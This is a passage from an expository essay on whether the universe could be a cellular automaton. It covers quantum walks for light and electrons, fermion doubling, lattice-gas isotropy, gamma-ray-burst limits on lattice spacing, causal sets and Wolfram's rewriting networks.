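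For light, they add a third option, in which the particle stays where it is along an axis. A similar condition then leads to three-by-three matrices $J_x$, $J_y$ and $J_z$, which describe a particle of spin 1. These matrices turn a vector $\mathbf v$ into a cross product, $(\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf J)\mathbf v = i\,\mathbf k\times\mathbf v$, and in ordinary space $i\mathbf k$ becomes the gradient $\nabla$. The walk therefore obeys

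$$i\,\frac{\partial\Psi}{\partial t} = \nabla\times\Psi.$$

If we write $\Psi = \mathbf E + i\mathbf B$ and separate the real and imaginary parts, we get $\partial\mathbf E/\partial t = \nabla\times\mathbf B$ and $\partial\mathbf B/\partial t = -\nabla\times\mathbf E$, the two Maxwell equations that describe how electric and magnetic fields change.

With only three internal dimensions, right-handed photons have positive energy and left-handed ones have negative energy. Brun and Mlodinow therefore double the internal space to six dimensions, using $\mathbf E + i\mathbf B$ and $\mathbf E - i\mathbf B$. Each momentum then has two states with positive energy, two with negative energy and two with zero energy. The two positive-energy states are the polarisations of real light, and keeping only these also yields the other two Maxwell equations for empty space. However, the free automaton does not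 remove the other four states.

### From one particle to many

Electrons are fermions, so swapping two of them must multiply the state by −1. On a line, particles can swap only by passing through each other, so it is enough to have a gate that applies a minus sign whenever two cross. In two or three dimensions, particles can go around each other without meeting, and Mlodinow and Brun proved a no-go theorem in 2020 that rules out the simple one-dimensional construction in those cases.

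They get around this by giving every possible particle its own label, making room for all the labels at every site, and allowing only states with the right signs. A lattice of 100 by 100 by 100 sites needs two million labels. The required memory therefore grows as the square of the volume, which is far slower than exponential growth but still violates Feynman's condition that memory grow in proportion to the volume. Other researchers build the minus signs into the definition of the cells.

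Photons don't need the signs, but any number of them can share a state. Brun and Mlodinow therefore put a harmonic oscillator at each site for every internal state. An oscillator has infinitely many levels, so their cells, though local, are not finite in Fredkin's sense.

### Particles with negative energy

For every solution of $\cos\omega = \cos m\cos k$ with energy $\omega$, there is another with energy $-\omega$. Brun and Mlodinow attribute this pairing to time-reversal symmetry. It causes no problems while particles do not interact, because a particle that starts with positive energy keeps it. For electrons, physicists can also use Dirac's solution and fill all the negative-energy levels. Photons cannot fill a level, so once they interact with electrons, the automaton could keep producing particle-antiparticle pairs, balancing their energy by emitting photons of negative energy.

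Strictly local interactions seem to make negative-energy states unavoidable. In Brun and Mlodinow's one-dimensional model, the energy of a right-moving photon has the same sign as its momentum $k$. An interaction at a single site creates a photon there in an equal superposition of all momenta, so half of the superposition has negative energy.

They then let each electron interact with photon states at several neighbouring sites and choose the strengths so that the negative-energy parts nearly cancel. With the best choice, the negative share falls from 50% for one site to 18% for two and 5% for three. In their calculations, which went up to 101 sites, each further site eventually reduces the share by a factor of about 5.8. The best strengths follow a bell curve almost exactly, so the interaction is weak at its edges.

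The share never reaches zero at any finite range, but on a Planck-scale lattice a range of 100 cells would still be indistinguishable from a point in any experiment. 't Hooft faces the same conflict between locality and positive energy and has no comparably simple remedy. But Brun and Mlodinow have shown the suppression only for one kind of interaction in one dimension. They expect it to be even stronger in three dimensions, where they would also have to deal with the zero-energy states. They also chose the strengths to get the desired result, and a theory of nature would need to explain them.

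### Unwanted copies of particles

Lattices tend to produce extra species of fermions. Waves with momentum $k$ and $k + 2\pi$ agree at every site, so momentum lies on a circle. Suppose time is continuous and a massless particle moves right, so its energy rises through zero as $k$ passes zero. If the energy is continuous, it must return to its starting value after $k$ goes around the circle, so it must fall through zero somewhere else. The low-energy waves near that second crossing are another particle, which moves left. For example, if we replace the derivative in the massless Dirac equation with a difference between neighbouring sites, the energy becomes $\sin k$, which is zero at both $k = 0$ and $k = \pi$. In three dimensions each component of the momentum has two such points, giving eight particles instead of one.

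Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981 that the problem is general. Massless fermions come in equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed species under a local Hamiltonian that is the same at every site and conserves charge. This is a serious obstacle to putting the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and their non-gravitational forces, on a lattice, because the weak force acts only on left-handed particles. Farrelly notes in *Insights from Quantum Information into Fundamental Physics* (2017) that the copies matter only when particles interact, since a free particle keeps its momentum and never becomes one of them.

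Discrete time offers a partial escape from doubling, because energy, like momentum, then lies on a circle, as it does in 't Hooft's automaton. A massless particle can have $\omega = k$ all the way round, so its energy never has to come back down through zero. Arrighi, Bény and Farrelly (2019), in *A quantum cellular automaton for one-dimensional QED*, concluded that their automaton had no doubling. But its dispersion relation, $\cos\omega = \cos m\cos k$, also holds if we add $\pi$ to both $k$ and $\omega$, so there is a copy of the particle near the highest energy. The copy exists because the particle moves at every step, so one that starts on an even cell never meets one that starts on an odd cell. We can therefore reverse the sign of the amplitudes on one of these two sets without affecting the other, which turns an ordinary wave into the copy.

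Researchers disagree about whether to call this doubling. Bakircioglu, Arnault and Arrighi (2025), in *Fermion Doubling in Quantum Cellular Automata*, say that it is, and Bakircioglu and Arnault (2026), in *Fermion-doubling problem in Chiral discretizations of Quantum field theory*, prove it for the one-dimensional walk. They find the problem a third as severe as in the standard lattice theory with discrete time, which is consistent with the walk having one unwanted copy and the lattice theory having three. Gupta and Short call the copy a "pseudo-doubler" because its energy isn't low.

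Pseudo-doublers may make empty space unstable. In *The Dirac Vacuum in Discrete Spacetime* (Gupta and Short, 2024), the filled energy levels run from $-\pi$ to 0 and the empty ones from 0 to $\pi$. Because these energies lie on a circle, the two ranges meet at $\pi$ as well as at 0. A particle just above $-\pi$ can therefore jump to a level just below $\pi$, which releases energy. Pseudo-doublers are the particles that could make this jump, so the vacuum would probably decay into pairs once particles interact. The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it with a full scattering calculation.

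In three dimensions, even the narrower definition gives doublers. Adding $\pi$ to one component of the momentum reverses the sign of the usual massless walk, so adding it to two components leaves the walk unchanged. This produces three extra low-energy particles of the original handedness. Gupta and Short list four more of the opposite handedness, near points where every component is $\pm\pi/2$. There are therefore four particles of each handedness near zero energy, the same balance that Nielsen and Ninomiya's theorem requires in continuous time.

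To fix this, Gupta and Short let the particle sometimes stay where it is. This connects the even and odd cells and removes every copy in one dimension. In three dimensions, it leaves two unwanted low-energy solutions that don't behave like Dirac particles but could still disturb collisions. Bakircioglu, Arnault and Arrighi instead treat the copies as extra "flavours" of particle, which preserves the symmetry between left and right. Gupta and Short reply that it is unclear whether this would give the right interactions.

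### Which theories researchers have recovered

Researchers have recovered the free equations for electrons, massless fermions and light from quantum cellular automata. Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and Paolo Perinotti derived the Dirac equation in 2014 from general requirements on networks of quantum systems, such as locality and homogeneity. With Alessandro Bisio, they later proposed an automaton in which photons are pairs of massless fermions. Their programme also includes an automaton for the Thirring model, and Wetterich reproduced that model with a classical rule.

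Trezzini, Bisio and Perinotti (2025), in *Renormalisation of Quantum Cellular Automata*, study when a quantum cellular automaton viewed at a larger scale is still a quantum cellular automaton. They group neighbouring cells into tiles, keep only some of each tile's states, and require several steps of the old rule to act as one step of a new rule. They solve the problem completely for a line of qubits grouped in pairs. A theory of nature would need something similar in three dimensions, because experiments probe only distances far larger than a Planck-sized cell.

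Pablo Arrighi and his colleagues have made the most progress in modelling forces. They first built a one-dimensional automaton for quantum electrodynamics (QED), the theory of electrons and light. *A relativistic discrete spacetime formulation of 3+1 QED* (Eon, Di Molfetta and colleagues, 2023) gives a three-dimensional version. In September 2026, Bakircioglu and Arrighi presented the first automaton for a force with a more complicated symmetry, SU(2), which is also part of the weak force. Each particle has a two-component "colour", and the laws must stay the same even if the colours are rotated differently at every site. An ordinary hop breaks this symmetry because the colours at the two sites follow different conventions. Bakircioglu and Arrighi therefore place a field on each link between sites. When a particle hops, the rule multiplies its colour by the link's matrix, which converts one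 site's convention into the other's.

So far this works in one dimension, where there are no magnetic effects. Bakircioglu and Arrighi derive the expected continuum equations to first order but have not proved that the automaton converges to them. Each link also has infinitely many possible states, so a computer would have to keep only finitely many of them. Bakircioglu and Arrighi leave three dimensions, larger symmetry groups such as the SU(3) of the strong force, and a solution to doubling for future work.

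Nobody has yet built an automaton for the full Standard Model, and the existing models take particle masses and the strengths of forces as inputs. Gravity is even further from being modeled this way. Quantum walks can reproduce a Dirac particle moving through curved spacetime, but the designer fixes the curvature in advance. In Einstein's theory, matter and energy determine the curvature, so an automaton for gravity would also need a rule for how particles change the geometry they move through.

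## How a grid can imitate the symmetries of space and time, and how experiment limits it

A square or cubic grid has preferred directions and a state of rest, but experiments have found no sign of either in nature. The quantum automata of Brun and Mlodinow show neither in waves much longer than a cell. It is fairly easy to hide a grid's preferred directions in this way, but much harder to hide its state of rest.

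### Distance on a grid

The mathematician Hermann Weyl argued in 1949 that space cannot consist of tiles. A square ten tiles wide also has ten tiles along its diagonal, so the diagonal should be as long as the side. By Pythagoras's theorem, it is about 1.41 times as long. Smaller tiles don't help, because a square with $10^{30}$ tiles along its side also has $10^{30}$ along its diagonal. If only tiles that share an edge count as neighbours, the shortest path between opposite corners takes twice as many steps as a side, which is also wrong.

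Fritz (2011), in *Velocity Polytopes of Periodic Graphs and a No-Go Theorem for Digital Physics*, extended the argument to every network that repeats like a crystal. A particle hops along one link per step, and Fritz asks what average velocities it can reach in the long run. Any long route is made from a finite set of basic pieces, each leading from a point in one repeating unit to the matching point in another, so the route's average velocity is a weighted average of theirs. In two dimensions, the possible velocities therefore fill a polygon. It is a diamond if each tile has four neighbours and a square if it has eight, but never a circle, so the top speed always depends on direction. A designer can get as close to a circle as desired, but only by putting many links into each repeating unit.

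Chen (2023), in *Why the Weyl Tile Argument is Wrong*, objects to Weyl's assumption that distance comes from counting tiles. We measure distance with rods and light, and their behaviour depends on the laws of motion as well as on the tiles. Chen's example is a tiny cat that steps at random to one of the four neighbouring tiles. If it starts at (0, 0), the probability that it is at $(x, y)$ after $n$ steps is

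$$\frac{1}{4^n}\binom{n}{\frac{n+x+y}{2}}\binom{n}{\frac{n+x-y}{2}},$$

provided that $x + y$ is even when $n$ is even and odd when $n$ is odd. Otherwise it is zero.

The formula is a product because each step changes both $x+y$ and $x-y$ by one, up or down, like two independent coin flips. After many steps, each follows a bell curve, and multiplying the two curves gives a probability proportional to $e^{-(x^2+y^2)/n}$, which depends only on the straight-line distance from the start. For example, the tiles (10, 0) and (6, 8) are both 10 units from the start. After 100 steps, the cat has a 0.235% chance of being on each, although it needs at least 10 steps to reach the first and 14 to reach the second.

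Fritz's theorem still applies to the cat. In 100 steps it could reach (100, 0) but not (71, 71), though both are about equally far away in a straight line. The diamond of reachable points matters only in the extremely rare runs where the cat hardly ever turns back. Chen proves a similar result for a quantum particle whose starting position is spread over many tiles. Fritz, whose theorem covers only classical particles, expects the direction dependence to survive for quantum particles with high momentum. Chen and Fritz can both be right, because a particle with high momentum has a short wavelength and is more sensitive to the tiles.

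One can also keep Weyl's view that geometry comes before the laws of motion, but change how distance works. In *Intrinsic Local Distances* (2023), Chen took the distances between nearby tiles as basic facts and derived all longer distances from them. This approximates ordinary geometry very well, but it requires a vast number of basic distances, and Chen later conceded that it was perhaps contrived.

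### Fluids on square and hexagonal grids

Researchers who simulated fluids faced the problem of direction in practice. In a lattice gas, particles hop along the lines of a grid and collide where the lines meet, and averaging over many particles gives the density and velocity of a fluid. Boghosian's *Lattice Gases and Cellular Automata* describes the HPP model, which Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau introduced in the mid-1970s. It uses a square grid. Each point holds at most one particle per direction, so four bits describe it. If exactly two particles meet head-on, they leave at right angles to their old paths. Otherwise, the particles pass through each other. These rules conserve the number of particles and their total momentum.

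Sound travels through the HPP gas at the same speed in every direction, as *Simulating Three-Dimensional Hydrodynamics on a Cellular-Automata Machine* points out, but the gas does not flow like a real fluid. For example, the drag on an obstacle depends on how the obstacle is turned relative to the grid.

In 1986 Frisch, Hasslacher and Pomeau solved this problem with the FHP model, and Wolfram found the same solution independently. Each point of their grid has six neighbours, at the corners of a hexagon. Two particles that meet head-on turn by 60 degrees, and three that meet symmetrically bounce back. Head-on collisions alone would conserve momentum separately along each of the three lines through a point, giving three conserved quantities instead of the two components that momentum has in a plane. The three-way collision is needed to remove the extra one.

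Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, depends on sums over the lattice directions in which each term multiplies four components. There is a simple test of whether such sums favour a direction. Choose a line at an angle $\theta$, take the component of each lattice direction along it, raise the components to the fourth power and add them up. With unit-length directions at angles $\alpha_j$, this is

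$$T_4(\theta) = \sum_j \cos^4(\theta - \alpha_j).$$

Along an axis of the square grid, two directions contribute 1 and two contribute 0, for a total of 2. At 45 degrees, each of the four contributes ¼, for a total of 1. On the hexagonal grid, a line along one of the lattice directions gives $1 + 1 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{16} = 2.25$. A line halfway between two neighboring directions gives $4 \times \tfrac{9}{16} = 2.25$, and a line at any other angle gives the same total. The table shows the same test with other powers.

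| Power | Square, along an axis | Square, at 45° | Hexagonal, along a direction | Hexagonal, halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.06 | 1.69 |

The speed of sound depends only on second powers, so it is the same in all directions even on the square grid. The usual equation for a viscous fluid depends on powers no higher than the fourth, so it has exactly the same form in all directions on the hexagonal grid. Sixth powers matter only where the flow changes sharply over a few cells, and there the hexagonal grid has preferred directions too.

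The FHP gas also has a state of rest, so a whirlpool in a steady current drifts at a speed that depends on the density, whereas in a real fluid it drifts at the speed of the current. Programmers can correct this by rescaling the velocity and pressure if the density is constant, or by adding particles with other speeds. The model is also noisy because it follows individual particles. By the early 1990s, most researchers who simulated simple fluids had switched to a method that calculates average numbers of particles directly.

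In three dimensions, no regular lattice passes the fourth-power test. In 1987 Frisch and colleagues found one that does in four dimensions. Its directions are all the lists of four numbers with two zeros and two entries of +1 or −1. There are six ways to place the zeros and four ways to choose the signs, which gives 24 directions. Ignoring the fourth number turns them into directions in ordinary space, where the twelve diagonal directions occur once each and the six along the axes occur twice. The fourth-power sum is 12 for every line. If the axis directions counted only once, the sum would be 10 along an axis and 11 along the diagonal of a cube's face. A programmer can choose to count the axis directions twice, but a theory of nature would need to explain why they count twice.

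### Left and right

The weak force violates mirror symmetry, so an automaton that describes nature must violate it too. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, October 2026) showed that this asymmetry can come from how symmetric rules are arranged, without any rule that distinguishes left from right.

Noronha's target was Wolfram's rule 110, which is computationally universal and distinguishes left from right. The ingredients are three rules that do neither:

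- Rule 36 makes a cell 1 if both neighbours are in the opposite state to the cell.
- Rule 37 does the same, and also makes a cell 1 if it and both neighbours are 0.
- Rule 5 makes a cell 1 if both neighbours are 0.

In all other cases the cell becomes 0. Each rule alone soon produces a frozen or repeating pattern. Noronha assigns them to successive cells in the repeating order 36, 37, 5, and writes a 0 of rule 110 as the block 100 and a 1 as the block 000. Three steps of the mixture then equal one step of rule 110. For example, a line of 1s is written as a row of 000 blocks, which become 011, then 100, and then 100 again. The result is a line of 0s, as it is under rule 110.

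Two alternating rules would not be enough, because ABAB… reads the same in both directions, while ABCABC… read backwards is CBACBA…, a different arrangement. The mixture does not need careful preparation, since more than 90% of Noronha's random starting configurations eventually settled into imitating rule 110.

The asymmetry has moved from the rule to the arrangement. If we treated each group of three cells as one cell with eight states, the mixture would be an ordinary automaton with a single asymmetric rule. The result gives designers more freedom in where to put the asymmetry, but it does not explain why the weak force is asymmetric. Noronha's rules are also irreversible, unlike most of those 't Hooft considers.

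### Why a grid has a state of rest

Averaging over many cells can hide a grid's directions because a wave that is long compared with the cells stays just as long when rotated. Motion, however, changes wavelengths. In special relativity, a lamp moving towards us at 60% of the speed of light sends us waves half as long as it would at rest, and a faster lamp can make them as short as we like. On a grid, no wave can be shorter than two cells. Lamps that move fast enough relative to the grid must therefore behave differently from lamps at rest, and this difference identifies the grid's own state of rest.

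Long before waves reach this limit, they can begin to travel at the wrong speed. Mlodinow and Brun (2025), in *Bounds on QCA Lattice Spacing from Data on Lorentz Violation*, calculated the effect for their quantum walk of light. Each of the walk's three moves, first along $x$, then $y$ and then $z$, rotates the photon's internal state by an angle proportional to its momentum along that axis. Rotations about different axes don't simply add up, so the total differs slightly from what Maxwell's equations require. If the photon has momentum $k$ (in units where $\hbar$ is 1), travels in the direction of a unit vector $(n_x, n_y, n_z)$, and the cells have width $\Delta x$, its speed is approximately

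$$v = c\,\big(1 - k\,\Delta x\; n_x n_y n_z\big).$$

The correction is proportional to both the photon's energy and the cell width. It is zero in any direction that lies in the plane of two axes, including along the axes themselves, because at least one of the three components is then zero. It is largest along the long diagonals of the cells, where $n_xn_yn_z$ is about ±0.19. In half of all directions the sign is negative, and high-energy light travels faster than $c$.

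### Light from a distant explosion

For a photon of visible light and Planck-sized cells, the correction is less than one part in $10^{28}$. But small differences in speed can add up over billions of years, and they are greater for high-energy photons. On 9 October 2022 the brightest gamma-ray burst on record, GRB 221009A, reached Earth from about two billion light-years away. The Large High Altitude Air Shower Observatory (LHAASO) in China recorded more than 64,000 of its photons, with energies from 0.2 to 7 TeV, roughly a trillion times that of a visible-light photon.

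*Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A* (Cao, Aharonian and colleagues, 2024) sorted these photons into ten groups by approximate energy and looked for delays between them. It models a linear effect as a photon speed of $c(1 \pm E/E_1)$, where $E$ is the photon's energy and $E_1$ is a fixed energy scale. If $E_1$ were the Planck energy, about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ GeV, a photon of 1 TeV would arrive about six seconds earlier or later than one of very low energy. Such a shift would have been noticeable, because the burst brightened and began to fade within about 20 seconds. The paper found no significant delay and concluded with 95% confidence that $E_1$ is at least $10^{20}$ GeV. *Lorentz Invariance Violation Limits from GRB 221009A* (Piran and Ofengeim, 2023) analysed the public data separately and put the limit slightly lower, at about six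 times the Planck energy.

An energy $E$ corresponds to a length $\hbar c/E$, so $10^{20}$ GeV corresponds to about $2 \times 10^{-36}$ m, an eighth of the Planck length. The burst would rule out Planck-sized cells only for some orientations of the grid, because the limit on cell size also depends on the factor $n_xn_yn_z$, and nobody knows how a cosmic grid would be oriented. Cells of exactly one Planck length would violate the limit only if $|n_xn_yn_z|$ were greater than about 0.12, which happens only in directions fairly close to a long diagonal.

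Because the orientation is unknown, Mlodinow and Brun use the root mean square of the factor over all directions. Its correct value is $1/\sqrt{105}$, or about 0.098, which means the cells are smaller than about $2 \times 10^{-35}$ m, just above the Planck length. Mlodinow and Brun give a lower bound of $5.8 \times 10^{-36}$ m because they take the root mean square to be 0.346, which is impossible since the factor's maximum is 0.19. Bursts from other parts of the sky would make it harder for an unlucky orientation to hide the effect. The Fermi satellite's observations of GRB 090510, an earlier burst, already give a similar limit on $E_1$.

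Polarised light provides a stronger test of this walk. Mlodinow and Brun state that left-handed and right-handed photons travel at the same speed, but the correction in their matrix for one step has opposite signs for the two. This difference would rotate the polarisation of light as it travels. With Planck-sized cells and a typical direction, the polarisation of visible light would turn nearly 200 times in a billion light-years. The number of turns would depend on the colour, so light with a range of colours would arrive unpolarised. However, astronomers see polarised light from galaxies more than a billion light-years away.

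This problem disappears if the photon moves along $x$, $y$, $z$ in one step and along $z$, $y$, $x$ in the next. Reversing its momentum then exactly undoes the double step, so the corrections linear in $\Delta x$ cancel and both polarisations have the same speed. The remaining correction is proportional to $(\Delta x)^2$, and the burst constrains it much less. Cao and colleagues put the energy scale for quadratic effects above $6.9 \times 10^{11}$ GeV, which corresponds to a length of about $3 \times 10^{-28}$ m. The cells could then be more than ten million times as wide as the Planck length.

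Mlodinow and Brun find it intriguing that their bound lies so close to the Planck length. They suggest that this is either a coincidence or a sign that no better bound is possible because space-time is discrete at that scale. But the bound comes from not finding an effect, and we would also expect to find none if space were continuous.

Laboratory experiments avoid the uncertainty about orientation, because physicists can turn their apparatus. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 looked for differences in the speed of light between directions. Modern versions compare the resonant frequencies of light or microwaves in cavities while a turntable or the Earth rotates them. Physicists have found no dependence on direction, to within one part in $10^{17}$ for infrared light and one part in $10^{18}$ for microwaves. Mlodinow and Brun derive a bound of $6.5 \times 10^{-26}$ m from these results,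 but they combine the microwave precision with the infrared wavelength and multiply by 0.385 where they should divide. With the infrared precision, their formula gives about $4 \times 10^{-24}$ m. Either bound is far weaker than the one from the burst, because the photons in these cavities have so little energy.

### How interactions enlarge the violation

All these estimates treat light as if it never interacted with anything. Collins, Perez and colleagues (2004) argue in *Lorentz invariance and quantum gravity* that interactions would make the effects of a preferred frame vastly larger.

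In quantum field theory, an electron constantly emits and reabsorbs short-lived photons, which affect how it moves. To calculate the effect, physicists add up the contributions from photons of every momentum. Each doubling of the momentum contributes about the same amount, so momenta near the Planck scale matter as much as low ones. If a grid gives the physics at that scale a preferred frame, the resulting violation of Lorentz symmetry also affects slow electrons.

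Collins and colleagues work this out for a simple particle that interacts with fermions with a strength $g$. They assume that the contributions fade out at momenta around a cutoff $\Lambda$, and describe the fading by a function $f$ of the momentum divided by $\Lambda$, which falls from 1 to 0. The particle's limiting speed then changes by a fraction of about $\xi/4$, where

$$\xi = \frac{g^2}{6\pi^2}\left[1 + 2\int_0^\infty x\, f'(x)^2\, dx\right].$$

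For example, if $f(x) = e^{-x}$, the integral is ¼ and the bracket is 1.5. With $g = 1$, the limiting speed changes by about 0.6%.

The cutoff $\Lambda$ does not appear in the result, so making the cells smaller does not reduce the violation. With only one kind of particle, we could hide the change by redefining our units of length and time. But different particles interact with different strengths, so their limiting speeds should differ by 0.1% to 10%. Experiments show that these speeds agree to well within one part in $10^{20}$.

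A lattice theory could still agree with experiment if its parameters had the right values, to about 18 decimal places, to cancel these differences. Collins and colleagues consider such fine-tuning unacceptable in a fundamental theory. They conclude that theorists need to find a mechanism that restores Lorentz invariance automatically, and that this is more important than searching for tiny violations with ever greater precision.

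One possible solution is a symmetry that forbids the harmful terms without being the full symmetry of relativity. Wilson's lattice gauge theory has one, because imaginary time enters its equations like a fourth dimension of space and the grid looks the same if we swap any two of the four axes. This rules out the harmful terms, much as the symmetry of the hexagonal grid rules out direction-dependent viscosity. An automaton that runs in real time has no such symmetry between time and space. *Supersymmetry and the Lorentz Fine Tuning Problem* considers supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between fermions and bosons, but experiments have not found the extra particles it predicts.

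Carlo Rovelli and Simone Speziale question whether a smallest length implies a preferred frame. In quantum mechanics, measuring angular momentum along any axis gives one of a discrete set of values, but this doesn't make any axis special. Measured lengths might likewise be discrete without making any frame special. This is a good reason not to treat every discrete theory as a grid, but it doesn't apply to an automaton whose cells have fixed positions.

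### Scattering points at random

*Lorentz Invariance Violation and its Role in Quantum Gravity Phenomenology* points to random lattices and causal sets as ways around the problem with regular grids. A causal set is a collection of separate events together with a record of which events can influence which others. To obtain one that resembles ordinary space-time, theorists scatter points through space-time at random, which they call sprinkling. With an average density of $\rho$, the probability that a region of space-time volume $V$ contains exactly $N$ points is

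$$P(N) = \frac{(\rho V)^N e^{-\rho V}}{N!}.$$

Observers moving relative to each other disagree about lengths and durations but agree about the space-time volume of a region, because lengths shrink by the same factor as durations grow. They therefore agree on all these probabilities. A random sprinkling still looks like a random sprinkling to a moving observer, unlike a regular grid, which looks squashed.

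The price is locality. In a causal set, the nearest thing to a neighbour is a direct predecessor, an earlier event that can influence a given event with no other event in between. Consider a world with one dimension of space, in units where the speed of light is 1. A point that lies a time $t$ before the given event and a distance $x$ to one side can influence it if $u = t - x$ and $v = t + x$ are both positive. The region between the two has volume $uv/2$, and the probability that it is empty is $e^{-\rho uv/2}$. The expected number of direct predecessors is therefore

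$$\int_0^\infty\!\!\int_0^\infty \frac{\rho}{2}\, e^{-\rho uv/2}\, dv\, du = \int_0^\infty \frac{du}{u} = \infty.$$

Each doubling of $u$ adds about 0.7 predecessors on average, and $u$ can double without limit. Nearly all of these predecessors are extremely far away and close to the paths of light rays. This follows from the symmetry. If an event had a nearby predecessor in one observer's frame, the same rule would have to give it predecessors just as close in every other observer's frame, and these predecessors can be arbitrarily far apart.

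A causal set therefore has no finite neighbourhood from which a rule could compute the next state, so it is not a cellular automaton. Rafael Sorkin, one of the founders of the approach, found a partial remedy for waves. He grouped an event's predecessors into layers according to how many events lie in between, and added up the wave's values in the first three layers with weights of 1, −2 and 1. On average, the contributions from distant events cancel and leave the ordinary wave equation. But the random fluctuations are large, and Sorkin had to spread the sum over many more layers to suppress them. This makes the equation non-local over distances much longer than the spacing between points.

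Discreteness of this kind could still have observable effects. Fay Dowker, Joe Henson and Sorkin proposed in 2004 that a particle moving through a causal set would swerve slightly at random, so its momentum would drift over time. Wolfram also gives up the fixed grid, but he keeps a local updating rule and claims to recover relativity from it.

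## Wolfram's rewriting networks: a world without a fixed grid

The work that led Wolfram to a world without a grid began with the simplest automata, the 256 rules for a line of two-state cells. Rules 30 and 110 convinced him that a program a few symbols long could produce behaviour as complicated as anything in nature.

### Rules 30 and 110

Under rule 30, a cell's next state is

$$s_{t+1}(x) = s_t(x-1) \oplus \big(s_t(x) \lor s_t(x+1)\big),$$

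where ∨ gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and ⊕ is XOR. A single live cell grows like this:

```
step 0   . . . . O . . . .
step 1   . . . O O O . . .
step 2   . . O O . . O . .
step 3   . O O . O O O O .
step 4   O O . . O . . . O
```

The left edge soon becomes regular, but the middle column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, looks so random that Wolfram proposed using it to generate random numbers.

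Some rules have shortcuts. Under rule 90, which makes nested triangles, the cell at position $x$ after $t$ steps is 1 exactly when $t+x$ is even and the binomial coefficient $\binom{t}{(t+x)/2}$ is odd. Comparing the binary digits of $t$ and $(t+x)/2$ shows whether the coefficient is odd, so finding a cell in row one million takes about 20 comparisons instead of a million steps. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is, in effect, to run it. He believes that rule 30 is irreducible but has not proved it, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether its middle column has a shortcut.

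Under rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 only if both neighbours are 1. Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram, proved that this rule is computationally universal. His proof uses cyclic tag systems, which are simple computers that can imitate any Turing machine. Each system has a word made of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of additions. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the word. If that symbol was 1, it attaches the current addition to the end. Either way, it then moves to the next addition, returning to the top of the list after the last one. With the additions 10 and 0, for example, the word 11 becomes 110, then 100, then 0010, then 010.

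Cook built a cyclic tag system out of the small structures that travel across rule 110's repeating background. Stationary structures hold the word, and a stream of structures from the right carries the additions. When the stream hits the first symbol, it erases that symbol. The next addition gets through if the symbol was a 1 and is destroyed if it was a 0. Another stream, from the left, turns whatever gets through into new stationary symbols at the far end of the word.

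Aaronson (2002), in a review of Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science*, points out that the programmer has to encode the starting line in an extremely complicated way, and that the methods then known for imitating Turing machines with tag systems were exponentially slow. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods removed the exponential slowdown in 2006, but the encoding is still complicated.

Wolfram generalised from such cases to his principle of computational equivalence, according to which almost every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple is as powerful as a universal computer. The principle implies that rule 30 is universal too, which Cook's proof doesn't show. Aaronson considers the principle little more than the conventional wisdom of computer scientists. For physics, it suggests that a very short program might be rich enough to produce our universe, but if the program's behaviour is irreducible,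 nobody may be able to run it far enough to recognise the result.

### Why Wolfram gave up the grid

*A New Kind of Science* (Wolfram, 2002) includes a two-dimensional automaton whose patterns grow into the same rounded shape whatever their orientation on the grid. But in the same book, Wolfram very much doubted that the universe is a giant cellular automaton. An automaton needs an array of cells to represent space and, separately, the states of those cells to represent what is in it. He thought it more plausible that a simple theory would make space and its contents from "the same stuff". In *What Is Spacetime, Really?* (2015), he added that it seemed wrong to build in a rigid space when every other feature of physics has to emerge.

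These are arguments from simplicity, and someone who doesn't expect the ultimate theory to be simple can ignore them. A more serious objection to the grid is that it has a state of rest, but a network doesn't automatically avoid this problem.

In Wolfram's network, the nodes have no positions, only links to other nodes. Three links per node are enough, because a node with more links, say five, can be replaced with a ring of five nodes that each have one outward link. The links also determine the network's dimension, which is $d$ if the number of nodes within $r$ steps of a starting node grows like $r^d$. In a honeycomb, where three links meet at every node, there are 15,151 nodes within 100 steps and 60,301 within 200. Doubling the distance roughly quadruples the count, so the honeycomb is two-dimensional. But the honeycomb repeats, so by Fritz's theorem its top speed depends on direction.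 To avoid this, Wolfram needs networks that are irregular at small scales.

Physics Today's review of *A New Kind of Science* called these ideas provocative speculations that were probably new. Aaronson disputed their novelty, noting that researchers in quantum gravity had already proposed networks of events that grow by local rules, and particles that are defects in a network.

### A rewriting rule at work

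Wolfram returned to the subject in 2019, when two young physicists, Jonathan Gorard and Max Piskunov, urged him to pursue a simpler version of the idea. Wolfram, in *A Class of Models with the Potential to Represent Fundamental Physics* (2020), describes a world made only of relations between elements. A relation such as {1, 2} is a link from element 1 to element 2. Relations may also join three or more elements, and the whole collection is then a hypergraph. A rule replaces one small group of relations with another, wherever it finds a match. One of Wolfram's examples is

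$$\{x,y\},\ \{x,z\} \;\rightarrow\; \{x,y\},\ \{x,w\},\ \{y,w\},\ \{z,w\}.$$

The letters stand for any elements, and $w$ is a new one. In words, whenever two links leave the same element, the rule removes one of them and connects all three elements to a newcomer. Starting with two links from element 1, we get:

```
start    {1,2} {1,3}
step 1   {1,2} {1,4} {2,4} {3,4}
step 2   {1,2} {1,5} {2,5} {4,5} {2,4} {3,4}
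step 3   {1,2} {1,6} {2,6} {5,6} {2,4} {2,7} {4,7} {5,7} {4,5} {3,4}
```

At step 1, $x, y, z$ are 1, 2, 3, and the new element is 4. At step 2, only {1,2} and {1,4} leave the same element, so the rule applies once. At step 3, it applies twice, once to the two relations from element 1 and once to the two from element 2. After 15 steps, Wolfram's run has 6,974 elements and 13,944 relations, and a drawing of it looks like a crumpled, intricate surface.

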